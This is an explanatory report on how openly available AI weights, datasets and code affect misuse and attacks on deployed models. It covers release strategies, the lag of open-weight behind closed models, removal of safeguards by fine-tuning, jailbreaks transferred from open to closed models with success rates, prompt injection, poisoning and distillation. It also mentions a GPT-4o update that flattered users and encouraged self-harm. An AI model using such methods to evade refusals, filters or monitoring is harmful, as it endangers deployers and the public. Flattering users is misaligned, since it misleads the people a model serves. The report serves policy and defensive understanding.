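# How public access to AI models, tools and data affects misuse and attacks on deployed models

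## What is an AI system built from, and which parts are now public?

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is software that has learned its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The general-purpose models behind today's chatbots can write text and computer code, make images and sound, and carry out many tasks on a computer with little help. Building one takes data, code, computing power and skilled people, and only a few laboratories have had all of these on a large scale. However, much of the data and code can now be downloaded for free, as can many finished models. This wider access affects how easily people can use a model to cause harm, and how easily they can attack a model that someone else has deployed.

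The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers build a model. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or sound. They then pre-train the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips pass the examples through a network of simple processing nodes, and the training program adjusts the strength of the connections between nodes whenever the network makes a mistake. Those strengths are the model's weights (or parameters), a long list of numbers that holds what the model has learned. The result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does, for instance to make it better at reading medical scans or refuse dangerous requests. Finally, someone connects the model to other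 software, such as a chat window, filters and web access, to make a system. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system with such models inside it. A deployed model is a model in use inside a product or service, together with the software, data and tools connected to it.

### The ingredients in 2019 and now

Code was public early. In 2014 a free software library called Caffe already came with a "zoo" of models to download, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), a survey by an industry analyst firm. By 2019 anyone could train a network with TensorFlow or PyTorch, free software from Google and Facebook. The number of AI-related projects on the code-sharing site GitHub grew from a million in 2020 to over five million in late 2025, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. However, the training code of the leading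 models mostly remains private.

Training data became public next. In 2019, anyone could copy web pages, but cleaning them for training took work, and OpenAI did not publish the dataset behind GPT-2, its language model of that year. EleutherAI, a loose collective of researchers, later released a large dataset called the Pile. People can now download ready-made datasets from model hubs, which are websites that host models and datasets. The number of datasets on Hugging Face, the main hub, rose from 711,000 to one million between January and August 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*.

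Public access to model weights has not grown steadily. Researchers shared the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, in 2012, and OpenAI shared those of GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, citing spam and offensive output among its reasons, then released it in full nine months later. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face found in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that, up to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed. People could therefore get weights in 2019 too, but those models could do much less than today's. By August 2026 Hugging Face held 2.96 million public model repositories, and Bengio and colleagues put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones. The number of repositories overstates the practical choice, because about half of the models on Hugging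 Face have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 account for almost half of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026).

Public access to computing power has grown least. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organizations can do it. Running or fine-tuning an existing model costs far less, and people could already rent chips for such work in 2019. The smaller open models run on local hardware, but RedMonk considers Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, impractical to run that way.

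Users of a hosted interface avoid this problem because the model runs on its owner's computers. The public had few such interfaces in 2019. OpenAI offered GPT-3 through one in 2020, and by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using a leading AI system every week. Even when a model's weights stay private, an interface lets other developers copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Google distills its own models, and American companies accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models.

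The newest part of an AI system is the software that lets a model act. The language models of 2019 only returned text. Developers now add software that gives a model memory, a web browser or the use of a computer, and call the result an agent. Hugging Face's documentation covers agents and libraries for building them.

### From closed to fully open

Users can reach a closed model only through an interface its developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and change. Its data and training code usually stay private, which is why "open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things. The Open Source Initiative defines an open-source system as one that people are free to use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Its developers must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the data for a skilled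 person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to release data that they cannot share.

Some people want developers to publish more than the weights, for the sake of science. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford University dismisses releasing weights without data or code as "open distribution". Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, publishes training data, intermediate versions and evaluations along with its weights. Whether developers release these extras matters less for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

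Solaiman arranges the possibilities on a gradient with six levels:

1. fully closed, where outsiders may not even know that the system exists;
2. gradual or staged release;
3. hosted access through a website or app;
4. access through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model;
5. downloadable weights;
6. fully open, with every component public.

The more open a model is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the less its developer can control it. People who can only send inputs and see outputs have black-box access, while people who can inspect the weights have white-box access. When people use a model through an interface, its developer can watch for abuse, limit the number of requests and cut off a user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access" and credits it to the researcher Toby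 Shevlane.

Staged release moves a model along this gradient. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, from small to large, and studied possible harms between releases. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes another version, in which the developer opens an interface to trusted partners or the public, looks for dangerous features, perhaps trains the model further, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. One technical specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) would release research papers and the outline of the architecture before any of this. Stability AI planned a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. A delay also does not prove that a developer is doing safety work. RedMonk thinks that most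 delays are now commercial, and finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American developers often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all.

Vetted access restricts who may use a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a more lasting scheme, in which security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access that block fewer requests. The company's generally available models refuse most cybersecurity work. Vetting works better for models used through an interface than for downloadable ones, because an approved person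 who has the weights can pass them on.

Making a model downloadable also weakens its safeguards, the measures against harmful use. Some safeguards, such as refusals, are trained into the model. Others, such as monitoring, filters and account bans, are applied around it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that users who run a model themselves can leave out the external safeguards, and that enough fine-tuning can undo the trained ones. The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a faulty version from all users. In their example, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of the closed GPT-4o after outsiders found in April 2025 that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

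Nobody can recall published weights, so much depends on pre-deployment checks, which are the tests, audits or reviews done before a model is released or put into use. A developer or regulator may also consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing models and other means.

Developers publish models anyway, for reasons that have little to do with these risks. Researchers can study an open model's internals, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that 235 companies had signed within about a week, argues for open weights on the grounds of lower cost, more competition and independence from any single supplier. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Governments also want independence. South Korea is paying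 for domestic models, and Landay points out that a US government order took two of Anthropic's closed models offline in June 2026. Companies also have commercial motives. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Alibaba's open models bring customers to its cloud business.

### Misuse and attack

Misuse is using a model to harm others, for instance by writing fraudulent letters. An attack on a deployed model targets a system that somebody else runs, to make it misbehave or to extract something from it. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction. From about 200 media reports from 2023 and early 2024, it identifies ten tactics that exploit what models can do, such as impersonation and forged evidence, and eight that compromise the AI systems themselves.

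However, they use the word "misuse" for both groups, and they count repurposing an open model as an attack. This is awkward because a person who retrains a downloaded copy for fraud hasn't broken into anyone's system, and the victims are the people who receive the fraudulent letters.

The two harms need separate treatment because they call for different defences, but one public resource can contribute to both. Bengio and colleagues give the example of open weights, which malicious users can fine-tune for harmful work. Malicious users may also be able to study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose owners would monitor and limit such probing. This second use relies on transfer, the tendency of an attack found on one model to work on another.

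### From a dataset to a shop's assistant

In an invented example, a university group publishes a cleaned collection of web pages and forum posts. A company, the developer, trains a base model on it and releases the weights. A two-person firm, the modifier, fine-tunes the model on sample conversations with shoppers and uploads the new version to a hub, the host. A furniture retailer, the deployer, downloads that version, connects it to its order records and to a tool that issues refunds, and puts it on its website to answer customers.

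| Role | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data and test results; afterwards, only what others report | Training and built-in refusals until release, then little beyond the licence terms |
| Modifier | The weights and its own fine-tuning examples | How the new version behaves, including whether the refusals survive |
| Host | The files, their descriptions and the download counts | What stays on its site, but no copy that has already left it |
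| Deployer | Customers' conversations and what the assistant does with its tools | Filters, permissions, the choice of model and the off switch |

If the retailer had rented a closed model, the developer would also have hosted it, and could have seen the requests and corrected a fault for every customer at once. With the open model, the developer's fix reaches the retailer's system only if the modifier rebuilds its version and the retailer installs it.

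The retailer's attack surface consists of all the points at which an outsider can influence the assistant or extract something from it, including some outside the retailer's own systems. Someone could plant material in the university's dataset to make the resulting model misbehave (data poisoning). A customer's message could contain hidden instructions that the assistant follows against the retailer's wishes (prompt injection). Because the weights are public, an attacker can also examine a copy of the model the retailer runs. A swindler may fine-tune the same base model to write fraudulent letters, which doesn't involve the retailer at all.

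When harm follows, it may be hard to tell who is at fault. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often across several jurisdictions, and that a single participant can introduce a harmful behaviour. Real chains also branch far more than the invented example. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

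## How much easier has it become to build or adapt a capable model?

Anyone who starts from published weights avoids most of the cost of training a model. How much this helps depends on how good published models are compared with those that companies keep private.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, 93 days on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model at that time was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days.

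Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found an average lag of four months over the first five months of 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that runs its own tests, has found longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months for what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind.

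These figures concern different models and dates, but the method of calculation also makes a large difference.

### Calculating the lag

An analyst first needs a common scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and models eventually solve nearly all the tasks in an old one, so analysts merge the results of many benchmarks. CAISI does this with item response theory, a technique from the study of school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

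p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty thus has an even chance of solving it. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the May evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

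The analyst then finds the date when closed models reached the open model's score. Epoch AI did this for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using its own merged scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and it counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

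That rule is generous, and the average lag grows from four months to six if the open model's central estimate has to be higher. The gap in scores is also more consistent with six months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI finds the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points amount to about seven months of progress.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and Raschka counted a lag of 93 days. The lag grows daily until the next open release, so figures taken on release day understate how far behind open models usually are.

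The choice of tests has perhaps the largest effect on the measured gap. GLM-5.2 was six months behind on CAISI's tests, but *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put it 3.4 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8. Similarly, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's.

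Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. The GLM-5.2 results fit this suspicion. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. The gap may instead be wider on PortBench because the test is harder. As an American agency, CAISI might also have an interest in making Chinese models look weak, but it committed to its benchmarks for the DeepSeek evaluation before it saw the results. CAISI's estimates of a longer lag therefore deserve at least as much weight as the developers' shorter estimates.

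Whether the gap between downloadable and closed models is closing is less clear. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that it had shortened over time. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes a narrowing over two years, to between four and eight months. However, Epoch AI's average was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. According to Raschka, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. These figures show no steady trend. But even if the lag stays constant, downloadable models improve as fast as closed ones, which are improving quickly.

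### What the lag leaves out

These lag figures cover only published models. Leading laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons, so the lag behind the best existing model is longer than any of these figures.

It also averages across skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture and six to seven months behind at hacking.

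The biggest omission is whether a model refuses harmful requests. Someone who wants help with a crime may get more from a model that is six months behind but complies than from a better one that refuses. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

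### The cost of running and fine-tuning

Companies that offer a model through an interface usually charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. People who run a model themselves rent chips by the hour or buy them.

Suppose a local history society wants short summaries of 10,000 old letters. Each letter takes 800 tokens to read and each summary 200 to write, so the job needs 8 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. The society could pay for a hosted model, or its members could correct 500 sample summaries, fine-tune a small open-weight model on them and run it on a rented chip. Suppose the second method takes ten hours on one chip.

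| Method | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted open-weight model (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | $1.74 per million tokens in, $3.48 out | about $21 |
| Hosted closed model of similar ability (GPT-5.4 mini) | $0.75 per million tokens in, $4.50 out | $15 |
| Small open-weight model, one rented 96-gigabyte card | $1.46 an hour | about $15 |
| Small open-weight model, one rented H100 | $2.74 an hour | about $27 |

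The token prices are those CAISI listed in May 2026. A model that reasons at length before it answers would use more tokens. The price of the 96-gigabyte card comes from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which gives typical rates on two rental markets in mid-November. For the H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 an hour from actual transactions in mid-October, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53.

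The ten hours are a guess, but the conclusion would hold even at a hundred hours, which would cost only $146 on the 96-gigabyte card. The larger burden is the members' time, since correcting 500 summaries at five minutes each takes 42 hours.

The closed model also costs less than the hosted open-weight model for this job. When CAISI compared the same two models on seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than the closed model, depending on the benchmark. So an open-weight model may save little money for ordinary work. Its main advantage is that users can modify it and keep their data to themselves.

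Buying hardware makes sense for heavier use or for private data. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to a copy of the finding on the Longterm Wiki. Models that fit on such a card have at most about 40 billion parameters, and their developers are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. For $2,500, a user could instead rent the 96-gigabyte card for about 1,700 hours, or ten weeks of continuous use.

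Prices are also falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If that continues, the $21 job will cost less than $2 a year from now.

Building a comparable model from scratch costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. An H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the training would take about four million chip-hours, or $11 million at the October transaction price. This rough figure leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate is that GPT-5 took 11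 times as many operations. The barrier to adapting a model has therefore fallen much further than the barrier to building one.

### What happens to the safeguards

Monitoring, filters and account bans work only if every request has to pass through a company's computers. Z.ai can apply them to the version of GLM-5.2 it hosts, and other hosts can add their own, but someone who runs the weights at home doesn't have to use any.

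Trained refusals come with the weights, but their quality varies. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past refusals). However, it refused none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. GLM-5.2 appeared better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting jailbreaks and attempts to hijack it when it worked as an agent. CAISI treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and users can also remove the refusals.

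Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Some use "unlearning", which aims to make a model lose dangerous knowledge or resist harmful retraining. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. Removing harmful material from the data before pre-training looks more durable, because the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues still call the protections for open-weight models immature.

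People can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models less cautious. The history society could end up with a model that refuses less often than the original, and might never notice.

No one can recall an altered version once it spreads. Tse and colleagues warn that after one person removes a model's refusals, many others can download the result. The developer cannot see this happen. It also cannot ensure that the model's text and images are marked as AI-made, because users can leave out or remove the mark. These admissions are somewhat more credible because Z.ai co-wrote the framework. Z.ai had published no safety framework with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

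Closed models have weak safeguards too. The research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that work across many kinds of request. The developers of these models can at least fix the hosted versions.

### How many altered models are there?

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is about 0.2% of the site's public model repositories a month later. The Qwen family alone has about 17 times as many derivatives as there are models with these tags, so most people who alter a model evidently do it for reasons other than removing safeguards.

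The number is a rough guide to how many altered models are available. It depends on labels that uploaders chose, so it misses altered models without such a label, and it may count several versions of the same model. A label doesn't prove that the alteration worked. For example, one uploader reports that an altered model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The count also doesn't show how many people use these models or what they use them for.

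People who remove safeguards deny that they are building tools for crime. The developer of one safeguard-removal program told Stokel-Walker that it only turns a model into "an answering machine". On this view, a refusal is the original company's decision about what adults may ask, and the person who asks remains responsible for what follows. The argument has some merit, since security professionals have lawful reasons to ask about attacks, and an unrestricted model may serve those who cannot or will not apply for vetted access to a closed one.

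The argument does not cover every upload. Stokel-Walker found several models that their uploaders advertised for offensive hacking. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by producing working malware. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, but removing a model's refusals does not by itself show such a purpose. In early October the site took down one model whose uploader had marketed it for attacks, but did not explain why similar ones stayed up.

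Critics mainly object to mass distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. How much this difference matters depends on how many would-be offenders lack the skill to do it themselves, which upload counts don't measure. Even Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lay the scientific basis for removing safeguards, feels "a bit torn".

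### What remains hard

The largest models still need a lot of hardware. Stored at one byte each, Kimi K3's parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to 18 chips but could lower quality. At the October transaction price, renting 18 to 35 chips costs $49 to $96 an hour, or roughly $36,000 to $70,000 a month, not counting the extra memory the model needs to run. Buying is harder still, since data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

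A company or a well-funded criminal group could afford these rents, but most individuals could not. Fine-tuning a model of this size generally takes more memory than running it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from open-weight models at the frontier. But cost is a weaker barrier than it seems, because an individual can pay a host by the token or use a smaller model that is some months further behind the best.

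Running a model well also takes skill. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips with the settings that Z.ai recommends, then reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check for mistakes. Without a particular prompt from Z.ai, the model's scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5 to 10%. A less careful user could get worse results from the same weights without knowing it.

Good data are scarce for anyone who wants to teach a model something new. A small set of examples can change a model's style or undo its refusals, because the model already has the underlying ability. If the model never learned a subject, the person modifying it has to find or write reliable material and know enough to recognise mistakes in it. This is probably why filtering the original training data holds up better than unlearning. Training a model from scratch also takes more and more data. Epoch AI found that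 the ratio of training text to active parameters (those a model uses for each token) in open-weight models had grown about threefold each year since 2022.

Finally, a model's answer is only text or code until someone acts on it. A scammer with a persuasive letter still needs victims' addresses and a way to collect the money without getting caught. Even when a model acts by itself, a test is easier than a real attack. The simulated company network in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for example, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Tse and colleagues therefore treat a model's capability as one of four factors that determine the risk, along with who might misuse the model, where people deploy it, and how well society can withstand the harm.

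## How does open access help someone attack a model already in use?

A person attacking a model that somebody else has deployed needs to find out where it fails, whereas misusing a model requires a working copy. Public weights and research code can make the search for failures quicker and harder to notice.

### Studying a model in private

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a critique of research on attacks, explains how much an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output, and so which change would do the most damage. An attacker with black-box access has to infer this from the model's answers, which usually takes many queries.

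A simple spam filter might give each of 10,000 words a score, then add up the scores of the words in a message. Anyone who has these scores, which are the filter's weights, can see which words make a message look less like spam. Without them, an attacker might have to send thousands of test messages to learn the same thing, and the mail company could notice. Modern models are far more complicated, but having their weights gives an attacker a similar advantage.

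Someone can study a downloaded copy of a model without the owner of the deployed version noticing. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that an attacker who runs the open-weight GLM-5.2 locally has "zero visibility to any provider or defender". Lanham was talking about people who use the model as a hacking tool, but the same applies to people who look for weaknesses in the model itself.

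However, the weights are only part of a deployed system. Eykholt and colleagues re-examine a published attack on software that flags suspicious requests for hospital records. The attacker, a staff member with white-box access, makes extra requests to disguise the one they want to hide. When the attacker knew the whole log of requests, that request escaped detection 77% of the time and the extra ones always did. When the attacker knew 30% of the log, that request escaped 70% of the time and the extra ones 25%. Even 30% of the log is almost 25,000 requests in an average week, while a doctor who worked every day would see about 140. Similarly, someone who downloads the model behind the furniture retailer's assistant still lacks the retailer's instructions, filters and order records.

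### Transfer from image classifiers to chatbots

If attacks transfer between models, an attacker can develop one privately on an open model and then use it on a closed one. Researchers first saw this transfer with image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could make a network misclassify a picture. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces one of their examples, a school bus that the network labeled an ostrich. Some of the altered pictures were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training pictures. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks make similar mistakes because they learn similar functions when trained on the same task.

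In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google without access to their weights, which had not been published. For each classifier, they trained a stand-in model on its answers and altered images so that the stand-in misclassified them. The hosted classifiers misclassified most of the same images.

Attacks developed on an open model can also work on closed language models, which had seemed harder targets than image models because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna, an open chatbot, to develop prompts that often got past GPT-3.5's refusals, less often GPT-4's, and rarely Claude 2's. They suspected that the prompts worked better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT conversations. If so, distilling a model also gives attackers a better stand-in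 for it.

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) compares two existing attacks, one that uses a model's weights and one that uses only its answers. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) tests prompts from several open models on five closed ones. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tests a new attack on two closed models.

| Experiment | Closed target | Share of attempts that succeeded |
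|---|---|---|
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | GPT-3.5 | 15.5% using weights, 7.5% using answers only |
| *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* | GPT-4 | 17% using weights, 9.5% using answers only |
| *Less Diverse, Less Safe* | o3-mini | 34% at best |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-4.1 | 44% to 47% |
| *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* | GPT-5 | 19% at best |

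The rates are not strictly comparable because the attacks differ. The 34% also makes the attack look more effective than it is, because the researchers tried only prompts that had already worked on an open model. If half of an attacker's prompts worked on the open model, and 34% of those then worked on the target model, the attack would succeed with 17% of all the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable of the five closed models in that experiment.

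Whether an attack transfers also depends on the model it was developed on. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), prompts found on stronger open models often worked on smaller ones, but the largest open model resisted most prompts found on others. Prompts from a single open model also worked on closed models "at high rates". *Less Diverse, Less Safe* reports that prompts transferred best from the open models that were hardest to break. A good stand-in therefore has to be fairly robust itself, so better open-weight models may also make better stand-ins.

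Attacks developed on open models can do more than get past a closed model's refusals. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes altered images that make a model ramble, which costs its operator money and computing time. The researchers made the images on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tried 50 of them on closed models. GPT-4o wrote 22.7% more words than it did under an earlier attack, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30.6% more. These percentages don't measure the increase over a normal answer.

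All these target models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and has replaced it several times since, so the rates are weak evidence about the closed models of late 2026.

### What stops a transferred attack

The attack's success rate fell from 47% on GPT-4.1 to 19% on GPT-5 partly because of filters outside the model. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports that in many of the failed attempts on closed models, the model had already begun to write a harmful answer when a separate filter cut it off. The success rates therefore understate how easily the models themselves can be fooled. A deployer who runs an open-weight model without such a filter loses much of the protection.

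Query limits hamper an attacker who has to search by trial and error on the deployed model. They do less against transfer attacks, because an attacker who has already developed the attack on another model may need only a few queries.

Monitoring has the same limitation. Eykholt and colleagues argue that probing looks so unlike ordinary use that simple detection could stop many existing attacks before they start, though not in every application. They think researchers have overlooked this because they usually assume an attacker has unlimited access and expect the model to withstand attacks without other defenses. Their argument is strongest for black-box attacks, because a defender can't see an attacker probing a private copy.

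### Products built on the same base model

Products that share a base model are also likely to share some of its flaws. Suppose an attacker spends 200 hours finding an input that makes the furniture retailer's assistant issue false refunds. If the retailer's model is unique, the attacker gets one victim, but if 500 shops have built assistants on the same base model and the input works on a tenth of them, the attacker gets 50.

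The evidence that attacks on an open base model also work on products built from it is mostly indirect. *ContextualJailbreak* found partial transfer between separate open models, which have much less in common than two versions of the same base model. However, fine-tuning can remove a weakness as well as add one, and each company has its own filters and permissions, so a flaw in the base model won't necessarily affect every product.

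Closed models also have this problem, since many companies use the same few. But the developer of a closed model can fix a shared flaw for all of them at once, while some of the many models derived from Qwen will probably never be fixed.

### Published attack code

Researchers publish the code for their attacks so that others can check the results. An attacker who reuses this code can skip much of the mathematics and programming. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Its entry *Adversarial AI Attack Implementations* covers attackers who look for existing open-source code. The entry mentions three research libraries, CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and notes that attackers may also adapt tools made for other purposes.

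The entry describes something attackers may do but gives no figures for how often they do it. The same libraries also help defenders test their own models, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox includes 31 defences against altered inputs, according to Eykholt and colleagues.

Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, warn that attacks developed in academic research often ignore operational conditions and may fail in practice. An intruder who has already broken into a company's computers can often interfere with its AI system by more ordinary means. Published code lowers the skill needed for the academic attacks, but they aren't always the easiest way to attack a system.

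### Copying a model through its interface

Anyone who can query a model can partly copy it by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The copy is inexact because the original weights stay with their owner, but it can still gain skills such as programming and step-by-step reasoning for much less than it would cost to develop them independently.

A model distilled from another, meaning trained on its answers, may not inherit its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the safeguards of its model Claude do not carry over. The company reports that in its own research, distilled models could gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either subject, but it gives no figures. A model distilled from Claude can still refuse harmful requests, however. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of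 distilling Claude, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests.

Companies in the United States made several accusations of distillation in 2026. In February OpenAI told a committee of Congress in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In the memo, quoted by The News, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond. At the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, of distillation on a wide scale, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

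Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. In September, Anthropic reported on seven companies. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Average per day, September report |
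|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
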